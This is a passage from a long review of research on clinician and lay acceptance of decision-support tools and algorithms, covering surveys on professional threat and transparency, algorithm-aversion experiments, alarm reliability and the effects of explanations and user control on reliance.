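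The strongest later result comes from Malaysia. In *Intention to adopt clinical decision support systems in a developing country*, Sambasivan, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2012) picked 450 doctors at random from 12 hospitals in and around Kuala Lumpur and received 309 usable questionnaires, in which doctors rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Among doctors with the same scores on the other measures, those who were one standard deviation higher on perceived threat were about 0.4 standard deviations lower on intention to use decision support (standardised coefficient −0.397). The belief that a system would improve their work was about as strongly associated with intention, but positively (0.403). Together with doctors' involvement in the decision to introduce a system, these two measures accounted for 47% of the variation in intention.

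In Sambasivan and colleagues' survey of Malaysian doctors, the average threat score was 3.15 out of 5, close to the midpoint, and the average intention to use decision support was higher, at 3.51. About 90% of the doctors had little or no experience of decision support, so they were mostly reacting to a system they imagined. A doctor who has used an ordinary alert system might give quite different scores. Sambasivan and colleagues also mention a belief among Malaysian doctors that such systems could replace them, which the researchers regard as a misconception.

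Threat had a weaker association with intention to use the tools in two later surveys. Among doctors in Palestinian hospitals, *The unmet needs of adopting clinical decision support system among physicians* (2024) found a coefficient of −0.216 for threat and 0.434 for expected performance. Involvement in the decision had no reliable association with intention among these doctors, although its coefficient was 0.236 in Malaysia. Among the NHS staff, Pye and colleagues found coefficients of −0.20 for threats to professional capabilities and 0.67 for usefulness.

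Adding the threat measure to the NHS model raised the share of variation in intention it explained from 78.3% to only 78.7%. Threat must therefore have overlapped heavily with the other measures. If a threatening tool also comes to seem less useful, as Walter and Lopez proposed, the small increase understates the importance of threat. But people who already think AI useless may also agree with other negative statements about it, in which case threat explains very little. A questionnaire filled in only once can't show which explanation is right. The figure for usefulness is also doubtful, because answers about usefulness and intention were so similar that the two scales barely passed as separate measures.

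It is also unclear how much of this threat concerned autonomy. The NHS scale combined statements about control over clinical decisions with statements about influence and the ability to provide effective care. Someone who thinks AI will make therapy worse could score high on it without caring who has authority over the decision. The researchers also measured threat to a person's sense of self, and when they put both threats into one model, neither was reliably associated with intention. The two overlapped too much for the researchers to separate their effects.

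Interviews show more clearly what people mean by a threat. *Exploring the role of professional identity in the implementation* (2024), a review of research on clinical decision support, found perceptions of threat in 65 studies and perceptions that a system enhanced professional identity in 34. These figures count the studies in which somebody voiced the feeling, so they don't show how common it is. One doctor said that a system's recommendation "makes me feel useless". In another study, junior doctors were inclined to accept a system's advice on antibiotics but had to override it when senior colleagues chose a different drug. A log would record those overrides under the junior doctors' names, although their seniors made the decision.

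Doctors who have used a tool may be less worried. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI system that recommended antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The interviews, held in the summer of 2024 to pretest the questions, lasted 14 to 34 minutes. Most of the doctors did not expect AI to reduce their clinical autonomy. "I'm not worried about a loss of autonomy," one said. "I can say that very clearly." Half of the themes the researchers identified had little or nothing to do with autonomy, even though the questions were designed to cover seven aspects of it.

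Seven doctors are too few to outweigh the surveys, and all of them had taken part in the project that developed the system, so they may have been unusually well disposed towards it. Their calm also depended on doctors continuing to make the decisions, a role all seven thought AI should not take over. Some foresaw pressure to follow its advice for financial reasons, and one expected health insurers to "advocate for listening to AI". Freidson contrasted this kind of outside control with professional judgment.

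*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026), a review of 35 studies, also found that mental health clinicians were more willing to accept AI as a supplement that left judgment and responsibility with them. They were more cautious about systems that acted on their own or affected riskier decisions. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of doctors wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it. Most of the tools in these studies only gave advice, so the answers are weak evidence of how doctors would respond to a tool they had to obey.

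### What clinicians mean by transparency

Nearly all clinicians say they want to understand an AI tool when researchers ask them directly. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other staff, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All 57 rated transparency as important, and 43 rated it as very important. Forty-five agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust.

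All 57 participants valued transparency, but only 22 had used AI in clinical practice, so a preference for transparency cannot explain why some used it and others did not. Of the 22 users, 12 chose insufficient training as a barrier, 12 chose lack of trust in the recommendations and seven chose disruption to their workflow. Opacity may explain some of the distrust, but interviewees also blamed bad data, such as unreliable vital signs in patients' records.

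Trust also varied with the patient's condition. Of the 57, 43 would trust AI's recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 25 would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Opacity alone does not explain this difference, since the AI was equally opaque in both cases. Clinicians may tolerate opacity when little is at stake, or they may think AI is less accurate for very sick patients.

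"Transparency" can mean giving the evidence for a recommendation or explaining how the software picked out the patient. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a version with a fuller rationale and a link to the supporting study, and two wanted a short message with a link. But a doctor cannot learn from a link to a study how the software picked out a particular patient. The paired alerts also differed in several ways at once, so the preference for more detail is uncertain.

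Other clinicians put similar weight on proof that a tool works. The doctors who used the anaemia tool all agreed that robust clinical evidence would do most to increase acceptance. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of respondents thought it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor them over time. A completely opaque tool could meet both demands. An emergency physician at Emory asked that a black box "at least make logical sense", which a doctor could check by comparing its advice with the patient's condition, without seeing inside the tool.

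Explanations may help to establish trust in a new tool and matter less as users become familiar with it. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) drew this conclusion in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, after interviewing seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. They showed the participants a prototype that predicts when a patient will deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. The participants valued such explanations in complex or unfamiliar situations, and thought that junior staff would need them more. Eleven of the 14 said that trust builds through repeated use and accurate predictions.

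None of the 14 had used an AI-driven decision support tool, so this conclusion rests on what they expected. Their expectation is reasonable, because a long record of correct alerts gives a nurse a reason to trust the tool that she lacks on the first day. But the researchers would have to follow the same people for months to confirm it, and might find that some stopped using the tool before they became familiar with it.

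The prototype used two explanation methods, which sometimes gave different reasons for the same prediction. This did not trouble the participants much as long as the prediction was right. Six said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong. However, every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so nobody had to decide whether to follow an alert that was wrong and badly explained.

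The most direct interview evidence that opacity causes rejection comes from *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 interview studies. Only one of those studies involved a tool that gave no explanation at all. That tool recommended doses of the antibiotic vancomycin to 13 critical care pharmacists in a test. They liked its purpose, and its advice was specific enough to act on, but they seldom followed it, which the study attributed to the tool being a black box. With only one such study, it is hard to know whether the pharmacists would have followed the advice if the tool had explained it.

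Clinicians in 13 of the 21 studies wanted to know which variables had most influenced a prediction. They mainly wanted to act on this information, so explanations that pointed to a patient's age or anything else they could not change were less useful to them. An anaesthetist complained that a prototype did not show what blood pressure would reduce the risk. An emergency doctor said of a sepsis risk score that "most of us ignore it" because it had not helped them decide what to do next. Explaining how the software calculated the score would not have met that objection unless the explanation also pointed to a treatment.

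### From answers to behaviour

Most of these studies measure intentions or opinions, and people do not always act on either. Pye and colleagues' models explained about 78% of the variation in people's intention to use generative AI but only about 45% in how often they said they used it at work. Even the second figure comes from comparing answers within a single questionnaire, which took about eight minutes. The questions on intention also asked people to assume they had access and permission, and in practice some NHS staff had neither. Ammenwerth's *Technology Acceptance Models in Health Informatics* describes two cases in which such models predicted adoption in health care, but also cites reviews that found their predictions unstable.

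Answers also depend on which options researchers offer. The American Medical Association asked doctors to rate 21 things that might help them adopt AI, and a majority rated 19 of them important. Doctors could rate as many items important as they liked, so the ratings show little about which one would change a doctor's mind. When the association made doctors choose by ranking seven kinds of regulation, 31% put clear rules on liability first, and this option had the best average rank. Liability is one of the rival explanations for rejection, and researchers who asked only about opacity, skill and autonomy would have missed it.

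Skill loss may look so prominent partly because researchers prompt people to consider it. When researchers named it, 74% of the clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey called it a leading risk and 88% of American doctors were at least mildly concerned. When Pye and colleagues asked an open question, at most a quarter of the answers from NHS staff mentioned it. These groups differ in profession, country and the tools they had in mind, and a risk is not the same as a reason for non-use, so the whole gap can't be attributed to prompting. Open questions can also understate a concern, because people leave out reasons they don't think of or would rather not admit. For example, a doctor may find it easier to tell a researcher that a tool is opaque than that it makes her feel less important.

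Researchers seldom look for people who used a tool and then stopped, though these people could say the most about abandonment. The American Medical Association asked only about current use, whereas the survey of AI note-taking in British general practice, unusually, counted past users separately. Abouzahra (2017), in a doctoral thesis on how long clinicians keep using decision support, observed that earlier research on health information systems had concentrated on whether people accept them. Most of the interview studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed concerned prototypes, and only eight involved tools in clinical use.

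Leaving out people who stopped using a tool can make a cause look much less common than it is. Suppose that 100 doctors try a tool and 30 stop because they can't see the reasons for its advice. Of the 70 who stay, seven have the same complaint but put up with it. In a survey of current users, 10% would object to the tool's opacity, compared with 37% of everyone who tried it. Surveys could understate concerns about autonomy or skill in the same way, so the calm of the seven German doctors may not be typical of everyone who has used such a tool.

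## Experiments on seeing a tool make mistakes

A survey of a tool's current users misses the people who gave it up. An experimenter can avoid this by deciding who sees the tool fail and recording what everyone does next. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such studies, which found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even though its forecasts were better than theirs.

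### Betting on a formula

The 361 participants in Study 1, mostly young adults, played admissions officers in a laboratory at the Wharton business school. They saw information about real past applicants to a business degree, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each later did, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model from the records of hundreds of past students, and that it used the same information.

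The researchers then split the participants at random into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's beside them, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, and could not switch partway through. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

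Random assignment separates the effect of watching the model from any prior dislike of formulas, which would be about equally common in all four groups. The group that saw only its own forecasts helps test whether practice alone makes people prefer their own judgment. But the design does not separate the effect of the model's errors from that of its successes, because everyone who watched the model saw both, and no group watched a model that was always right. The studies therefore measure the effect of seeing an imperfect record rather than a single error.

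In Study 1, people who had watched the model were much less likely to bet on it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, gives the exact counts for Study 3b, the largest of the five studies. In that study, 1,036 online workers forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The three groups that practised saw ten forecasts, and everyone bet on just one.

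| What participants saw before betting | Participants | Share who bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of participants who had not seen the model perform chose to bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors did not reliably change people's choices. The model's forecasts were off by 4.3 places on average, compared with 8.3 for the participants' forecasts. Betting on the model would have earned participants an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for betting on themselves.

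Study 3a was a smaller version of the same experiment, with similar results. In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were still less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation. Pride may still play a part, because people seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, although that comparison is between separate experiments.

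None of the participants were professionals doing their own job, so they had no career or patients at stake. In the admissions task, their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.16 with the actual results, against 0.53 for the model. Someone with real skill would have better grounds for preferring her own judgment. But professional training may not change how readily people reject advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 44.4% of the time, compared with 45.1% for members of the public.

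### Confidence in the model and in oneself

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 3b, average confidence in the model was 3.75 in the control group and 3.34 among people who had watched only the model. Average self-confidence was 2.92 in the control group and 2.78 among people who had seen only their own forecasts, a difference that could be due to chance. In all four studies that tested this, watching the model reduced confidence in it. Watching the human forecaster reduced confidence in that person only in Study 4, where the forecaster was a stranger.

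These ratings don't fit a simple version of Lee and Moray's theory, in which people choose whichever they trust more. In Study 3b, participants who had watched only the model were still more confident in it than in themselves on average (3.34 against 2.83), but 56% of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. People seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would use it, in line with Gao and Lee's threshold for switching to automation. But participants gave their ratings after placing their bets, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their bets.

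Study 2 shows that self-confidence matters too. All 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, but the researchers paid each of them under one of three rules. Some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made the task easier. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants under the two stricter rules and less likely to choose the model, although they were no less confident in it.

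### When losing confidence is reasonable

A loss of confidence can be fair, because people may have expected too much. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had watched the model expected 15, which was closer to the true figure of about six. People who had seen only their own forecasts lowered their expectations of themselves by about the same proportion. They expected to get eight states exactly right, while the control group expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figure was about two.

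The participants' mistake was betting on the worse forecaster, and even that was sometimes defensible. In Study 1, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, a difference hard to detect in 15 forecasts. Of the 90 people who saw both records, only 61 saw the model do better, so the other 29 had some reason to bet on themselves.

The stronger evidence of unfairness comes from people who saw the model outperform the human forecaster. Across the five studies, they made up 83% of those who saw both records. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, they were less likely to choose the model than people who knew it only from a description, even though they had seen better evidence for it. The difference in Study 3a was in the same direction but could have been chance.

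One explanation is that people interpret the same mistake differently depending on who or what made it. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests that if people assume a formula follows simple, fixed rules, they may take its error as a sign that the rules are bad. A person's error could have other explanations, and the person may improve. Dietvorst's participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. That belief is often reasonable, but it didn't help them here because they had little chance to learn without feedback during the ten paid forecasts. Lombrozo also doubts that "aversion" is the right word, since people can prefer one thing without disliking the other.

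Whether a single error justifies dropping a tool depends on how much the user already knew about it. Suppose a doctor who is right in 85% of cases has to choose between her own judgment and a new tool. She thinks the tool is equally likely to be a good one, which errs in 5% of cases, or a poor one, which errs in 20%. Its expected accuracy is 87.5%, so she should begin by following it. If it gets the first case wrong, the chance that it is a poor tool rises to 80% (0.20 / 0.25). Its expected accuracy then falls to 83%, so she should switch to her own judgment.

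If the same error comes after 40 correct answers, the chance that the tool is poor is only about 0.4%, and the doctor should keep following it. So a single error can be a sound reason to stop only if it comes early. Even then, if she keeps checking the tool after a wrong first answer, five correct answers in a row should be enough for her to start following it again.

A worker can also have a sound reason to reject a tool she knows is good. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers whose reputation depends on whether they follow or override an algorithm. Less skilled workers would make better forecasts by following it, but they sometimes override it because following it may suggest that they have no useful judgment to add. This can't explain the bets in the 2015 studies, where nobody's reputation was at stake. But a manager who sees staff overriding a good tool after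 it has made a mistake might blame the mistake when the staff are protecting their reputations.

### Obvious errors

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in algorithms faster after errors, whatever their context or severity. But other experiments suggest that some errors, especially obvious ones, reduce trust more than others.

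Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how obvious mistakes affect people's trust in an aid that helps them search for targets on a screen. *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. When the aid had missed several targets that were easy to see, participants trusted themselves over it, even on complex displays where it gave the correct answer. When its misses were hard to notice, they trusted the aid over themselves. False alarms had a similar effect to easy misses when the aid flagged things that were obviously not targets. After easy misses, participants also became more willing to report a target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change.

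A person who fails at easy cases will usually fail at hard ones too. But different cases may be hard for a machine, so an obvious error may be weak evidence of how it performs where people struggle. If an aid is right in 90% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while its user is right in 99% and 60%, she should ignore it when the answer looks obvious and follow it when she is unsure. Madhavan's participants instead let their aid's failures on easy cases discourage them from following it on hard ones.

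Opacity makes this mistake harder to avoid because the user must judge the tool mostly by her own sense of what is difficult. When Dr. C's mammography software marked only some of the calcifications, it may have made an obvious error or detected a difference she could not see.

### False alarms and misses

Alarm designers can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, so it matters which kind of error users tolerate better. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting object on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. The value left that range in half of the 80 trials.

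One group had no alarm to help with the gauge, and another had an alarm that was always right. The remaining two groups had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for trusting its silence. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Misses did reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. Students whose alarm gave false alarms did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues take this as a sign that these students were still watching the gauge, even though their alarm never missed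 a failure.

Dixon and colleagues report a similar pattern in an earlier eye-tracking experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. In that experiment, frequent false alarms drew people's attention towards the raw readings and away from their other tasks.

False alarms also hurt performance at the gauge more than missed failures did. On a standard measure of how well people distinguish real failures from normal readings, students with no alarm scored 3.03, those whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, and those whose alarm sounded falsely scored 2.04. Each group had only about eight people, but the difference between the two groups with unreliable alarms was unlikely to be due to chance.

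Misses can be worse than false alarms in other conditions. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, asked student pilots to do a steering task while watching a display for aircraft on course to pass too close. An alert that was right 75% of the time helped them. In one experiment it made as many misses as false alarms, and in another it made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second version, but they identified those aircraft more accurately and steered better.

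The share of false alarms may explain the difference. False alarms made up 28% of the alerts in the second pilot experiment but 44% of the alarms that disrupted Dixon's students. So a designer may be able to accept some more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses without driving users away, but only up to a point. When alarms for rare events are used in practice, the share that are false can be far higher than in either experiment.

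### Staying with a poor aid

People do not always abandon tools that make mistakes. Many of Dixon's students kept relying on an alarm that was right only 60% of the time. Those whose alarm often sounded falsely agreed with 35% of its false alarms and did worse than students with no alarm, whose performance they could have matched by ignoring it. Wickens and Colcombe cite other studies in which people kept depending on aids that were less than about 75% reliable, even though they would have done better without them.

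People can also underuse a very good aid. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, participants looked for knives in X-ray images with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and they used it less than they should have. The students who sorted faulty products in the 2019 experiment made both kinds of mistake.

The 2015 studies could not have revealed this mixture, because participants had to rely on either the model or themselves for all the paid forecasts. The alarm in Dixon's study kept sounding whether or not the students trusted it. Because they had two jobs to do at once, they may have found it easier to accept an alarm than to read a difficult gauge. Most hospital alerts are more like Dixon's alarm, since staff often can't switch them off and are usually busy. In those conditions, visible errors may lead to selective or inconsistent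 use more often than to abandonment.

### How general the effect is

*Replication report resources*, a set of teaching notes, lists only one published replication of the main result. Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021 and found an effect of similar size. This makes the result fairly secure for that task, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for skilled people working in their own field.

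There is less evidence that people prefer human advice in general. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no such preference in a forecasting experiment. But bad advice reduced people's use of the automated adviser more than their use of the human one, which supports the narrower claim about errors. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) cites experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people were more receptive to advice from a machine than from a person.

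Xin Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to reconcile such results by combining 163 studies that had more than 80,000 participants in total. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to be tailored to an individual. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the researchers propose that people prefer a human if either condition fails.

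The second condition could matter a lot in medicine, where doctors often insist that each patient is different. There is a hint of this in the 2015 studies, where participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not when the task was to rank states. Visible errors matter for the first condition, because people who have seen a tool fail may no longer think it is more capable than they are.

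Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers have a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI is more favourable than about 42% of responses to the human alternative, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The researchers think consumers' resistance depends on context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

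Neither meta-analysis undermines the 2015 result, because a general preference is different from a reaction to errors. In Study 3b, most participants who had not seen the model perform chose to bet on it, so the study famous for algorithm aversion also contains evidence of the opposite. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research suggesting that people's preference for algorithms declines as they see more of the algorithm's performance. A professional might likewise welcome a tool because of its published accuracy, then lose enthusiasm after seeing its errors for a few weeks, and a survey taken before the tool arrived would not detect this change.

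Trust partly returned in the simulated juice plant, but an experiment with a single bet can't test for such a recovery. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used a fault-diagnosis aid before it failed. Failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct recommendations did. A failure can therefore be useful if people have been checking the aid's recommendations too little.

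Recovery can be slow even when people reason correctly, as the doctor in the earlier example did. It also required her to keep looking at the tool's answers after she stopped following them. Busy professionals may not do that, especially if they can only accept or reject each answer. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

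## Experiments on explanations and on control over the output

If people become more willing to use an algorithm once they can modify its forecasts, lack of control was probably part of the reason they were reluctant. Researchers can test opacity similarly, by giving only some people an explanation and comparing how the two groups behave.

An explanation can affect how much people like a tool, how often they follow it, and whether they follow it only when it is right. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor follows it in 60 of those 80 and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. If an explanation leads her to follow it in 66 of the cases where it is right and 4 where it is wrong, her decisions improve, although she still follows it 70 times. An explanation that only sounds convincing might raise the numbers to 72 and 16. She would then follow the tool 88 times, but she would also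 accept six more of its mistakes than she did without an explanation.

### Telling people why a tool fails

Dzindolet and colleagues describe an early series of experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Each of about 200 slides appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half of them contained a soldier. The students answered and then saw the verdict of a program that, according to the researchers, looked for contrasts suggesting a human being. At the end, they chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the program's on ten random slides. Of the students who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

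*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three studies that used this task. Students considered the program trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the program more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

This is some of the best evidence that opacity causes disuse. People who cannot make sense of an error may conclude that the whole program is faulty, but if they know that a tree's shadow can look like a man, they may treat the error as a limited fault. However, the researchers explained only why the program made errors in general, not how it reached each verdict. A general explanation can make people more forgiving of a tool's errors without helping them spot the next one, which would explain why students also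 relied more on programs that did not warrant it.

### Showing how a model works

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, showed people the whole model. Their 280 online participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the time, the type of day and four facts about the weather. A model made the same predictions from the same information, and everyone knew that it was off by 80 bicycles on average. It started from a constant and added a separate contribution for each of the six factors:

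*prediction* = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₆(*x*₆)

Each *f* can be drawn as a graph that shows, for example, how the temperature raises or lowers the prediction. About half of the participants saw the six graphs, which together show everything the model does, and the rest saw none.

Before making 20 predictions, 180 of the participants had to choose between using the model and relying on their own judgment. Of those who had seen the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied them.

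The graphs may also have helped people predict more accurately. Participants who saw them were off by 109 bicycles on average, compared with 116 for the others, though this difference too could be due to chance. The gap was widest among people who could not adjust the model, at 122 compared with 137. Many of them were predicting on their own, and the graphs may have taught them how the weather affects rentals. An explanation can therefore improve people's work without making them use the tool more.

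These graphs might have had less effect than the explanation in the soldier experiments for at least two reasons. The students had seen their program make mistakes, while Bohlen's participants knew only the model's average error and so had no strange mistake to explain. Bicycle rentals are also easy to understand. Few people would be puzzled by a model that predicts fewer rentals in the rain, so its opacity may not have bothered the participants. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that transparency could matter more in complex fields such as medicine.

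### Giving doctors the reasons for a diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each read 20 short case descriptions with one or two scans and typed a diagnosis. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Of these three, one group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and one saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

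Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. Neither the diagnosis alone nor the list clearly improved accuracy over working without AI. Yet radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

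Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis repeated it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Those who saw the list gave its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The list may have discouraged them from considering other diagnoses.

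Seeing GPT-4's reasoning made radiologists agree more often with its correct diagnoses, as one would expect if opacity had been causing disuse. But nearly all of the increase came from cases in which the diagnosis was right and the explanation was wrong, where agreement rose from 81% to 94%. When the explanation was sound, agreement rose only from 90.1% to 90.8%. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that radiologists were carefully checking the reasoning. These figures also count a radiologist as following GPT-4 whenever the two diagnoses matched, even if she had ignored its advice and reached the same answer herself.

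The advice also differed in quality. Asking a language model to reason step by step can improve its answers, and GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it did so, compared with 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning may have helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

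*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis to members of the public and to doctors. The 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They did this both with and without the AI, which was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, in the form of a heat map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images or a written account by a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

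| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the plain diagnosis, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, both changes mean that explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They still improved accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, explanations would help as long as it was right more than about 58% of the time. But this benefit comes from persuasion, and a tool could achieve the same by sounding more certain.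 According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes the results, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The plain diagnosis raised doctors' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did help doctors match their confidence to their accuracy.

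Xu and colleagues also found that the AI's mistakes did not mislead doctors the way they misled the public. Expertise may have protected the doctors, but their accuracy also had less room to fall, since it started at 11.5%, compared with about 70% for the public. The researchers warn that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its answer before giving their own. Dzindolet and colleagues had found something similar with the camouflaged soldiers. Students who saw the program's answer first erred on 27% of the slides it got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which suggests that its mistakes misled some of them. Doctors who judge an image before looking at the software's result, as Dr. C did with her mammograms, may avoid some of its errors, but they may also be more inclined to stick to their own view when their view is wrong.

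Specialists seem to like explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations in the terms their field uses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with an AI that gave no explanations to 82.7% with one that did. Accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse, although some would have changed by chance anyway.

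### Letting people adjust the output

Participants in the 2015 studies had to use the model for all of their paid forecasts or for none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, relaxed this rule. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test, as a percentile, from nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that a statistical model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who could not change the model's estimates, 32% chose to use them instead of their own. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace any 10 of the 20.

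The second study, with 816 online workers, varied how far people could move the estimates.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | n/a |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

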